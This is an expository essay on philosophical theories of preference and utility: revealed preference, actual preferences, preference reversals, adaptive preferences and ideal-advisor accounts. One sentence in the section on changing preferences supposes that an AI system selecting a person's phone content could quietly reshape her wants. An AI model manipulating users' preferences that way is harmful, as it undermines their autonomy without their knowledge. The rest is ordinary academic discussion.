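Suppose someone explains Maya's evening on her phone by saying that she prefers scrolling to music. If her preference is just the fact that she chooses scrolling over music, this amounts to saying that she scrolled because she scrolls. Some behaviourists accept this. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who calls the idea that someone chooses one thing over another because it has more utility for her the "Causal Utility Fallacy". He thinks we assign it more utility because she chooses it. But other economists cite preferences as causes of what people buy, and a behaviourist has to explain what those economists could mean.

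Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by unifying, which means showing that an event belongs to a wider pattern, without naming a cause. Thoma finds an early version of this idea in the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain although the map-maker used nothing but the terrain to draw it. Similarly, someone who learns that Maya scrolls whenever her phone is within reach can understand last night's scrolling as part of a routine. But the pattern doesn't explain why Maya has this routine, which her friend may want to know, just as a map of England doesn't explain why there are hills in Derbyshire.

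Three years later Vredenburgh went further and argued that behavioural preferences can be causes. She treats a preference as a disposition, a simple rule that leads to the same choice across a type of context. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents of two kinds, say dogs and cats, occupy cells on a grid. Each stays put if the share of its own kind in the adjacent cells reaches a threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell where the threshold is met. If the two groups are about equal in size and have the same threshold, the grid stays mixed when that threshold is below one third and separates into blocks of dogs and blocks of cats when it is above one third. Changing the threshold changes the final pattern, so the threshold helps explain the pattern, even though the model includes nothing about what the animals think or feel.

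Vredenburgh thinks such dispositions are especially good explanations when many different psychologies could produce them, when nobody can clearly separate an agent's preference from her surroundings, or when her surroundings are a large part of the cause. For example, people might move away from neighbours unlike themselves out of fear, snobbery or a wish to hear their own language, and their city could end up divided in much the same way whatever the motive. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher and longtime critic of behaviourism, thinks this kind of explanation is impossible. According to Vredenburgh, he holds that only a mental state could combine with a belief to produce a choice.

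Beck attacks the causal defence with a thought experiment. Someone picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. The independence axiom links the two preferences, and some economists take one to determine the other. If the preferences simply are the choices, then changing only her first choice should change her second. But suppose a bump to the elbow makes her pick up the tea. Whatever led her to reach for coffee has not changed, so she will still take the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever causes them, and Beck thinks that is what economists mean by her preference.

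His argument is convincing against anyone who identifies preferences with actual choices. It has less force against Vredenburgh, because a bump to the elbow doesn't alter a disposition. Beck responds to this sort of defence by asking how it differs from functionalism. Whatever the answer, a disposition is more than a record of choices. A dog that has always had dogs in four fifths of the cells around it has never moved, and its record would be the same whether its threshold were 0.4 or 0.6. We would need to see what it does among more cats to find out which threshold it has.

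### The last apple, and coffee before a meeting

Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the basket and goes without, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. If we describe her options as "an apple" and "nothing", she picks nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, and no strict ranking of the two fits both choices. But her behaviour isn't confused, and the conflict disappears if we distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple and leaving one behind.

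Thoma describes a similar case from her kitchen. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because on the second day she has an important meeting and wants to keep calm. Both drinks are available each time, and she would go to a little trouble to get the one she chooses, so she isn't indifferent. Her flatmate can represent her choices by a consistent preference only if he includes the meeting in his description of the outcomes. To cover other mornings, he may also have to mention how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, and whether she is trying to impress a guest who drinks tea.

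These details make preferences in decision theory very different from those we ordinarily talk about. Thoma may never form an attitude towards "coffee on a morning with no meeting, enough milk and no guest". She may just think of coffee and make some. She argues that this supports behaviourism, since a mentalist would have to claim that she holds such attitudes anyway. Beck replies that a functionalist can identify her preference with the whole process that leads her to coffee on some mornings and tea on others, whether or not she is aware of that process.

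Both sides need to limit how much detail the description of an option can include. Schwarz imagines someone who takes an apple rather than a banana. She may want to leave the banana for him, she may like to take whatever is on the left, or she may prefer apples only on Monday afternoons in Paris. If economists allow for everything she might care about, no option ever appears twice, and the method of revealed preference breaks down.

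The shopper who bought tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and cocoa on Wednesday made purchases that formed a cycle, so no utilities for the three drinks could fit them. But if we count Monday's tea and Tuesday's tea as different outcomes, and do the same for the other drinks, we can give a utility of 1 to whatever she bought each day and 0 to everything else. This function fits her purchases perfectly, but a function constructed the same way would fit any other purchases she might have made. A good fit is therefore no evidence of anything if we are free to redescribe options after seeing what someone chose. The function also gives no forecast for Thursday, because it assigns no utilities to Thursday's drinks.

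Economists usually avoid the problem by allowing preferences only between bundles of goods. The same bundles can appear in more than one choice, so a person's choices can conflict and the theory can be tested. But Schwarz thinks the resulting utility functions often misrepresent what people value, because people also care about other things, such as who gets the last apple.

John Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are a reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of several, but the day of the week is usually no reason to distinguish one cup of tea from another. José Luis Bermúdez thinks this is circular. Buchak (2009), in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, explains that we would have to know which preferences are rational before we could describe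 the options and use decision theory to judge whether someone's preferences are rational. The circle seems avoidable if we can judge what counts as a good reason without decision theory, as we do with manners. But we can't get such judgements from a record of choices, so a behaviourist can't use Broome's rule without adding a standard of her own.

How finely to describe options may also depend on what the descriptions are for. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, people tended to choose the certain rescue. When the options were 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, they tended to gamble. The two problems differ only in wording. Predicting the answers requires treating "200 saved" and "400 lost" as different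 options, but someone who wants to judge or improve the answers will probably treat them as one option, so that the reversal counts as a mistake. According to Buchak, Bermúdez concludes that no single rule for distinguishing options can serve both purposes.

### When a fitted function predicts a new choice

Economists often use the choices they have observed to infer choices they haven't. In a description by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that Beck quotes, an economist starts with a family of possible utility functions, estimates which one best fits the data, and predicts that people in new situations will choose whatever maximises that function.

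The record of past choices and the consistency conditions are sometimes enough to predict a new choice. If Maya has chosen scrolling over music and music over sleep, transitivity implies that she will choose scrolling over sleep, even if nobody has seen her face that choice. For an option unlike any in the record, the prediction depends on the family of functions the economist picked at the start.

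Suppose two economists study a diary of Maya's evenings that includes some nights without her phone or her piano. Both assign scrolling a utility of 4, music 3 and sleep 2, and both rank visiting her neighbour last, but they explain that ranking differently. One thinks she enjoys conversation but hates leaving the house, while the other thinks she doesn't mind going out but finds conversation dull. If the neighbour offered to come to her instead, the first economist would expect her to enjoy the visit and the second would not.

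| | Conversation | Leaving the house | Maya visits the neighbour | The neighbour visits Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 5 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second economist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first economist predicts that Maya will put down her phone and invite the neighbour in, while the second predicts that she would rather go to bed. Both economists' utility functions fit every evening in the diary. More evenings of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between the functions, because going out and conversation have always come together. A single evening with only conversation or only going out could show which function predicts her choice correctly.

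Beck imagines observing Thoma's coffee drinker only on mornings without a meeting. A function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every choice we saw, but it would be wrong about what produces those choices, because it rules out the process that will lead her to choose tea on the day of a meeting. *Conditional revealed preference*, a post on an internet forum, argues more generally that claims about someone's values should predict what she would do in substantially different situations, for example if she had different information or expected other people to behave differently.

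A utility function that fits her past choices therefore gives a reliable forecast only if several other conditions hold. The description of her options has to include every feature that affects her choice and differs between the old situations and the new one. Either her past choices or a correct assumption about the form of her utility function must settle how much each of these features counts. The forecaster also has to know what the chooser believes about the new options, and the process behind her choices must not have changed. If these conditions hold, she will choose the option with the highest fitted utility, or one of them if there is a tie, but the record of her choices can't by itself show that they hold.

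Evidence other than choices can help here. In Guala's example, which Beck retells, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to contribute and regrets that the fair won't happen, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. They make the same choice, but Tony's regret is a reason to expect that he would pay if he thought others would. A behaviourist can say that the two men are disposed to act differently in other circumstances, but she has no obvious explanation of why regret is evidence of this before those circumstances arise.

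People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may have wanted Hillary Clinton to become president in 2008 or a hurricane to miss Puerto Rico. Marty can vote, but he can't choose who wins. To use his past votes to predict how he would vote between two new candidates, we would need to know what he liked about the old ones.

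### Advice from one's own record

Now suppose that all these conditions hold and that an economist can predict Maya's evenings without error. Tonight her phone is on the table, and the function ranks scrolling first. If she asks the economist what to do, "scroll" is a poor answer because it only predicts what she will do anyway. *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, another forum post, warns readers not to look for their utility function in their own behaviour. In the comments, its author adds that someone who tried to optimise her revealed preferences would be like a falling apple trying to optimise falling.

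Prediction and advice also differ in what follows when Maya does something else. If she plays the piano tonight, the prediction that she would scroll was false, and the economist should revise the utility function. If a friend had advised her to go to bed early and she played the piano instead, the advice might still have been good, and she might have made a mistake. Utilities that merely describe her choices therefore can't show that any particular choice was wrong.

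A behaviourist can advise people only to be consistent. According to Buchak, Bermúdez grants that decision theory on this reading requires people to have consistent preferences, but denies that this is enough to judge their choices, because it does not restrict what they choose in new situations. When the neighbour offers to come round, Maya reveals one preference by accepting and another by declining, and neither conflicts with anything she has done.

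Bermúdez's claim is too strong where a new choice involves only old options. If Maya has chosen scrolling over music and music over sleep, choosing sleep over scrolling would complete a cycle, provided the options are the same as before. But consistency only rules out the combination of all three choices. She could scroll again tonight, or decide that her earlier evenings of scrolling were the mistake.

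Bermúdez argues that one possible improvement, counting something as a person's preference only when her choices and words agree, leads to a regress. Maya scrolls but says she would rather play music, so she has to decide which of the two to endorse. On this proposal, she first needs a considered preference between them, and if her words and choices disagree about that too, she faces the same problem again.

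Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks that a mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that normative decision theory requires the behaviouristic reading, on which utilities merely represent an agent's preferences. In his favour, the mentalistic reading makes the advice to maximise expected utility hard to justify. If Maya's utilities measured how strongly she wants things, she could reasonably ask why she should rank gambles by the average strength of her desires rather than play safe. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem wouldn't give her a reason, as the case of Jones and his whisky showed. If utilities only represent her preferences, she doesn't need one, because she only has to make sure that her preferences satisfy the axioms, and a utility function that represents them will then exist.

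This kind of advice can help even with unfamiliar choices. A patient may not know how to compare long courses of treatment with many possible results. If she can say how she would choose in a few simple gambles, her doctor can calculate utilities from her answers and work out which treatment fits them. Bermúdez's objection doesn't apply here, because the axioms connect the new choice to ones she has already considered. But the result gives her a reason to choose that treatment only because she stands by her simple answers. Maya doesn't stand by the evenings she has spent on her phone, so a calculation based on them would give her no reason to scroll.

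Bermúdez considers utilities that measure how good outcomes are, rather than what anyone prefers. An observer could use these to criticise a choice even in a new situation. Bermúdez argues that they couldn't guide the person choosing, because she can rely only on her beliefs about what is good. He also holds that a theory can't be a standard for judging choices unless people can use it to make them. Buchak finds this puzzling, because his own discussion allows us to criticise someone for things she can't reason about at the time, such as how she has set up the problem. She suggests that we may be able to assess choices with a theory that can't guide them. A friend who knows that the neighbour has no other visitors might think that Maya should go, though Maya can't take this into account until someone tells her.

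The same friend could use Maya's revealed preferences to predict that she will play the piano if he takes her phone home with him, and that she will go to bed if he also locks the piano. He can work out from her diary the effect of anything he might do for her, but he has to ask her whether she wants him to do any of it.

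## Actual preferences: what a person now prefers

The friend learns about Maya's actual preferences by asking her. These preferences are the ranking she holds now, mistakes included. This ranking is the natural source of utilities if he wants to help her without substituting his judgement for hers. But he can use it only if she has one, and it may depend on false beliefs or on years of having few options.

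### Hausman's definition

Daniel Hausman defines preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations". As Hausman (2024) explains, a preference is comparative because, unlike a want, it ranks one alternative against another. It is subjective because it ranks the alternatives as the person understands them, and it is an evaluation only in the sense that it ranks them and influences her choices. It is total because it takes in everything she treats as relevant, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Jill might rank some options by how much she would enjoy them, and again by how much they would benefit her uncle. Either ranking would be her preference only if nothing else mattered to her.

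A total ranking can still be careless. Jill's might rest on a whim, and she might abandon it as soon as she thinks about it. Hausman says preferences are total because economists use them, together with beliefs and constraints, to predict choices. If a moral scruple could compete with Jill's preferences, she might not choose the option she ranked highest, so he treats the scruple as one of the things that shape her ranking.

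Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, replies that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of this kind, although he thinks Hausman offers a useful model of the theory. According to Hausman, Angner also objects that no real mind carries out such exhaustive comparisons. Hausman agrees that nobody has a complete ranking of everything, but he regards completeness as an idealisation that works well enough when there are few alternatives, as when a car buyer compares a shortlist. He also concedes that economists can attribute preferences to committees, animals and robots, so his definition covers only human preferences.

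An economist forecasting car sales could agree with Angner and leave "preference" undefined without making the forecast worse. But anyone who proposes to give people what they prefer needs to define the term, because people would get different things if their preferences were ranked by enjoyment rather than by duty.

### Urges, likings and choices

Hausman (2012) observes in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that in everyday life we ask about someone's preferences by asking which alternative she would choose, likes better, or thinks would be better. These questions often have the same answer, but not for Maya. She would choose her phone. She probably enjoys an early night least, since she is asleep for most of it, yet she ranks it second. She thinks an evening of music would be best.

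An urge can be even further from a preference. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he has no interest in music or news and doesn't mind silence. In *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in this merely behavioural sense from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. Maya's reaching for her phone may be closer to the man's habit than to her love of the piano.

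Hausman's account doesn't fit this case easily. If preferences, beliefs and constraints determine what people choose, then Maya must prefer scrolling at the moment she freely picks up her phone. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, notes that Hausman accepts that economists' notion of preference leaves no room to discuss weakness of will. That may not matter for predicting sales, but a friend deciding whether to hide the phone needs to know which ranking Maya stands by when she thinks about her evenings as a whole, even if she acts on a different one at nine o'clock.

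False beliefs separate preferences from choices too, as when Sam ate wasabi that she took for avocado.

### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Even a person with true beliefs and no unwanted urges may not choose what she expects to be best for herself. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between her choices, her interests, her welfare and her idea of what should be done "must be a bit of a fool". He criticised economists for assuming that a single ranking describes all four.

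Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. His example is learning that someone is being tortured. If the knowledge makes you sick and you act to stop the torture, you act from sympathy, and you gain something when it ends. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. You might then knowingly choose what is worse for you, so we can't infer your expected advantage from your choice.

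Sen and Hausman agree on this, but disagree about whether a committed person acts against her preferences. In an example from Sen that Lehtinen discusses, a man on a plane lowers his window shade so that the passenger beside him can play a silly computer game. Sen thinks the man may be acting against his own preference, out of courtesy. Hausman replies that if the man accepts the rules of courtesy, then lowering the shade is what he most prefers. Lehtinen finds this implausible as a description of the man, but he agrees with Hausman that game theorists should include in a player's payoffs everything that motivates her. Otherwise, when some players care about more than cash, a game with cash prizes might be mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

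As Hausman uses the term, the man's utility is higher with the shade down. This would predict what he does, but it would be a mistake to lower the shade for his enjoyment. Sen proposed adding *metarankings*, which rank a person's possible rankings. For example, Maya might put her neighbour last tonight and still wish she were someone who put the neighbour first.

### The case for relying on actual preferences

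Suppose the friend wants to know what would make Maya's evening go well, and starts from a list of things that are good in any life, such as health, friendship and learning. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, points out that it is unclear how to weigh the items when people have different ideas of a good life, and suspects that any list will be paternalistic. The friend could aim at Maya's happiness instead, but she may care about some things more than being happy. If he tries to work out what she would want with more information, he has to guess, and she may not recognise the result as her own view. Her actual ranking already includes how she weighs health against music and friendship, and he can learn a good deal about it by asking her.

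Basing a person's good on her actual preferences also fits the idea that what is good for her must be something she can care about. It would be odd to tell Maya that her life is going splendidly because it is full of things she doesn't care about. A theory based on what she actually wants can't imply this.

However, respect for Maya's judgement is a good reason to let her decide, but a weaker reason to believe that she decides well. Her friend might give the phone back because it is hers, while thinking she would be better off asleep. As Decancq explains, Hausman holds that what self-interested and well-informed people prefer is evidence of what is good for them. On his view, they prefer it because it is good for them, and preferring something isn't enough to make it good for them. Anyone who treats preferences as the source of value has to say instead that things are good for people because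 they prefer them, which is hard to defend if people have no settled ranking until someone asks them for one.

### Gaps and circles

The simplest case of a missing ranking is incompleteness, where a person has not ranked some options against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sometimes only one ranking could fill the gap, and she can find it by learning more or thinking harder about what she already cares about. In other cases, several rankings could fill it, and nothing yet determines which. She may also have gaps she can't fill at all, such as when she cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. Many gaps are harmless. If she prefers one of five objects to all the others, she can choose it without ranking the remaining four.

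A gap in a person's preferences differs from indifference. Suppose Maya can't decide between a job teaching music and a job as a nurse. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for teaching would make her prefer teaching. If the extra money leaves her just as undecided, she doesn't rank the two jobs at all, even as equal, and no single utility function can represent her attitude.

We could use several utility functions instead, and say that Maya prefers one outcome to another only if every function ranks it higher. One function might give teaching 6 and nursing 4, while another gives teaching 4 and nursing 6. If the extra money adds 0.1 to teaching, both functions rank the better-paid teaching job above the original one, but only the first ranks it above nursing. This describes Maya well, but a friend who has to accept one of the jobs for her couldn't use it to choose between teaching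 and nursing.

Some preferences are complete but form a cycle. Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he can get $10,000 for turning it up by one setting, which adds a negligible amount of pain. He can never turn it down. Every week he prefers to go up, but eventually he may be in such pain that he would give up his whole fortune to return to 0. No utility function fits all his preferences, although he understands his situation and none of the weekly choices looks foolish by itself.

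### Bets that people choose but price lower

People may also rank options differently depending on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. If both answers came from one ranking, the students would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

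In the first experiment, 173 students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Of these, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. In the second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for each bet, and the third experiment used real bets. The rates below are calculated from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

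| Experiment | Students | Price requested | Bets played | Reversals after choosing the P bet | Reversals after choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | Selling | No | 83% | 6% |
| Second | 66 | Buying | No | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 | Selling | Yes | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment was small, but students answered each question three times, and before the last answer the experimenter reminded them of the first two. After a student named his price for a bet, a roulette wheel determined a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the counteroffer amount. Otherwise, he played it. Asking for more than the bet was worth to him could only make him miss offers he would have been glad to accept, so it was in his interest to be honest.

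Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. The students' prices fit this explanation. In the first experiment, they priced the $ bets at $3.56 above their average payoff, but the P bets at 7 cents below theirs. In the second, the size of the possible losses affected students' choices but not their prices, while the size of the prizes affected their prices but not their choices. This is hard to explain if choices and prices simply reflect the same underlying ranking.

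The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that stronger incentives and stricter controls would eliminate preference reversals. In their first experiment, one group received a flat payment, while the other knew that one of its decisions, drawn at random, would count for real money. Among choices of the P bet, 56% led to a reversal in the flat-payment group and 70% in the real-money group. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Collins and James (2015) note that a 1996 experiment by Cox and Grether made reversals less common.

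People may have cyclical preferences, or they may have a consistent ranking that one of the two tasks distorts. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this by inferring each bet's value to a person from her repeated choices, rather than asking her for a price. Most people's choices varied from one occasion to the next, but their tendencies were mostly consistent: if someone usually chose X over Y and Y over Z, she usually chose X over Z. The reversals largely disappeared when values were inferred this way, but were common when the same people stated values directly.

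So most people do seem to have a rough ranking of bets like these, but the prices they name are a poor guide to it. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that governments that ask citizens what they would pay for environmental projects could favour projects the citizens would reject in a direct choice. But direct choices can be inconsistent too. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, people chose differently when the options were reworded. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference in response to a question, in which case the person asking partly determines the answer.

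### Preferences that adapt and preferences that change

A stable ranking can still be a concern because of how the person came to have it. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argued that people similarly stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they don't notice or control. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available. He asked why we should judge people's circumstances by whether their wants are satisfied, if those wants have adapted to the circumstances.

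Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied this worry to severe deprivation. Sen cites a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one in forty widows described their health as ill or indifferent. He thought the widows were in fact more deprived. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

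However, silence doesn't prove that someone's preferences have adapted. A woman who never asks for clean water may still prefer it to dirty water but believe that asking is pointless. Even the fox in the fable only changes his mind about whether the grapes are sweet, and still prefers sweet grapes to sour ones. Elster's objection applies more clearly to a woman who would refuse even free schooling because she has learned to think that school is not for people like her. Utilities taken from her ranking would give no reason to offer her schooling. Nussbaum avoids this result by using a list of ten things that everyone should be able to do or be.

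Defenders of actual preferences can reply that circumstances shape everyone's wants. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted too, but we would not dismiss her love of swimming. Critics therefore need a way to separate the adapted preferences that count from those that don't, and it is hard to see how they could do this without a standard outside the person's own preferences, which defenders wanted to avoid.

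Preferences also change for ordinary reasons. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he hates the idea at fifty, his childhood wish seems to give him no reason to go. But counting only what someone wants at present would also be a mistake. Suppose Maya wants to give her piano away tonight, but from next week onwards will wish she had kept it. A friend who takes it tonight would satisfy her present preference but frustrate one she will hold for much longer.

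If we instead counted each preference for as long as the person holds it, anyone who made Maya want only what was easy to provide would raise her score. An AI system that chose what she saw on her phone might do this without her noticing. She could object that she does not want to become someone with those preferences, which is the kind of attitude Sen's metarankings describe. But someone able to change what she wants might also be able to change that attitude.

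### A drink from a polluted river

In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she actually wants, which Murphy (1999) calls the "Simple" theory. Many philosophers think that only informed preferences should count, because of cases like that of a thirsty hiker who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that the water is polluted. Heathwood argues that the theory can deal with ill-informed desires like this one, and with the irrational, base and pointless desires that critics have also thought defective.

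He replies that the hiker's desire to drink counts like any other, but satisfying it frustrates more of her other desires. She wants to be free of pain, to finish her walk and to sleep through the night, and the polluted water will prevent all three. If quenching her thirst adds 3 to her welfare and these frustrations subtract 10, the drink leaves her worse off by 7. The theory can therefore imply that drinking is bad for her overall, without reference to what she would want if she knew about the pollution.

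A friend who does know can reach the same conclusion before she drinks. According to Decancq, Hausman distinguishes a person's *final* preferences, which are about the alternatives themselves, from her *distal* preferences, which are about their properties and consequences. The hiker's final preference for drinking depends on a false belief, but her distal preferences for quenching her thirst and staying well do not. Her friend can satisfy these existing distal preferences by offering her clean water.

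*Desires based on false beliefs* (2010), a philosophy blog post, applies a similar idea to someone who wants to harm Joe. Ordinarily, this desire is conditional on something the person believes about Joe, so harming Joe would not satisfy it if the belief were false. But a person could want to harm Joe unconditionally and just happen to lose the desire on learning more. The post argues that a theory based on people's desires should accept this more unusual desire as it stands. The false belief gives us no reason in either case to replace actual desires with informed ones.

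Heathwood's reply works for the hiker because she has other desires that the polluted water will frustrate. The woman who doesn't want schooling may have no desire that staying at home frustrates. Heathwood could compare her life with the one she would have had at school, where she might have wanted more and got more of what she wanted. That would be a reason to offer her schooling, but it depends on desires she does not have yet. It would be an equally good reason to give her any other new desires that were strong and easy to satisfy.

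## Ideal preferences: what a person would prefer if better informed

Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. He prefers drinking the mixture to leaving it alone, but a friend who took it away could fairly tell him that he would have wanted this if he had known what it was. Theories of ideal preference build on this idea by deriving a person's utilities from what she would prefer under improved conditions.

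The man who mistakes petrol for gin already wants gin and already wants not to be poisoned, so, like the hiker at the polluted river, he has existing desires that count against the drink. His case therefore isn't enough to show that we need a theory of ideal preferences. The theory matters more when information would give someone a desire she lacks. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple but has no wish to try it. Even here, one could say that he already wants tasty food and doesn't know that pineapple is tasty. A similar explanation is harder to give for the woman who has learned not to want schooling. She might want it if she knew what it was like, but that depends on which improvements we imagine.

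### What each theory improves

According to Sobel, Williams required only that a person be free of false beliefs. Henry Sidgwick had considered a more demanding standard in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), on which a person's good is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick wanted the forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual". Tonight, Maya would have to know how the visit to her neighbour would go and how tired she would be the next morning, and also feel the force of both. Only the forecast changes, and she responds to it with the character she already has.

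In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls relevant facts to mind at the moments when they bear on her desire. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. One attitude that might not survive, to use Harsanyi's example, is a dislike of a stranger whose accent recalls a bad teacher. Knowing that the stranger is a different man may not remove the dislike at once, but it might fade if the person reminded herself of this every time they met. Brandt excluded praise, blame and reward from the process because he wanted any change in desire to come from the facts alone. He also limited the facts to those available in the person's own time, which has the odd result that a patient might not rationally want an undiscovered cure.

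Harsanyi's account idealizes a person's reasoning and state of mind as well as her information. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he distinguishes her *manifest* preferences, shown in her behaviour, from her *true* preferences. Her manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Jack the smoker, for example, may already know all the risks, in which case thinking about them calmly would help him more than further information.

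Harsanyi adopts this definition because he accepts "preference autonomy", the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for her. He thinks that when we say she wants something bad for her, we can only mean that it conflicts with what she prefers at some deeper level. He also excludes malicious and other antisocial preferences from social utility, even when they are true preferences. In his later work he adds that preferences must be genuine, which rules out a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands many times a day and tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable. A person with full self-knowledge might recognize that he had talked himself into a taste, but the hand-washer may have no false beliefs to correct.

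David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to want to desire it, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. As Sobel points out, this requires accurate imagination rather than knowledge of every truth. Maya needn't know how old her neighbour's kitchen table is, but she would have to imagine correctly what an evening at that table would be like. Lewis also asks what she would want to desire, so a craving she would rather be without doesn't make its object a value.

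### Railton's dehydrated traveller

An improved person may have desires that suit only her improved self. Someone who knows everything has no wish to learn more, for example, but it would be a mistake to conclude that learning is worthless to the rest of us. Peter Railton deals with this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986). He calls the actual person A, and the same person with full information, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means A+. There are then two ways to define what is good for A:

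- X is good for A if A+ would want X for himself.
- X is good for A if A+ would want A to want X, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton chooses the second definition, which makes A+ an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach and dehydrate him further. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and he also knows that clear fluids would soon help, that Lonnie would find them distasteful, and that feeling better would ease Lonnie's homesickness too. So Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place.

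Suppose Lonnie needs a phrase book to ask for the fluids. Lonnie-Plus knows every language, so he has no use for one. If we gave Lonnie what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, Lonnie would go without the book and perhaps without the fluids. But as an adviser, Lonnie-Plus would tell Lonnie to pick up the book, because he takes account of what Lonnie doesn't know.

Lonnie-Plus's advice also produces a ranking of Lonnie's options, which utilities could represent. But Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks on offer, not because of the advice. He thinks these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend the fluids.

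### Whether an adviser could compare whole lives

Lonnie-Plus has only to compare drinks. A utility function over everything that could happen to Lonnie would need an adviser who could compare all the lives he might lead. In 1994 Sobel, who would later defend such theories against a different objection, argued that no adviser could do this. *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out his argument in steps. In simplified form, they are:

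1. An adviser's preferences can settle what is good for a person only if she values each life open to that person correctly.
2. To value a life correctly, she must know what living it would be like, and some experiences can't be learned about from a description.
3. She must therefore live the lives herself, either remembering each one as she goes on to the next or forgetting it.
4. If she remembers them, her memories change what the later lives are like for her. After many first kisses, she can't find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.
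5. If she forgets them, she ends up with a separate judgement from inside each life. These judgements may conflict, and nothing tells her which to trust.

Anton Tupa rejects the second step in a 2006 thesis that the post describes, because he thinks an adviser could know enough about a life to assess it without taking up the point of view of the person living it. In another 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell objects to the demand for perfect accuracy. The adviser he proposes compares lives two at a time and ranks them roughly correctly, as people do with flavours of ice cream. The post argues that Sobel's demand would defeat any moral theory, since we can always invent a case that is too hard for the theory.

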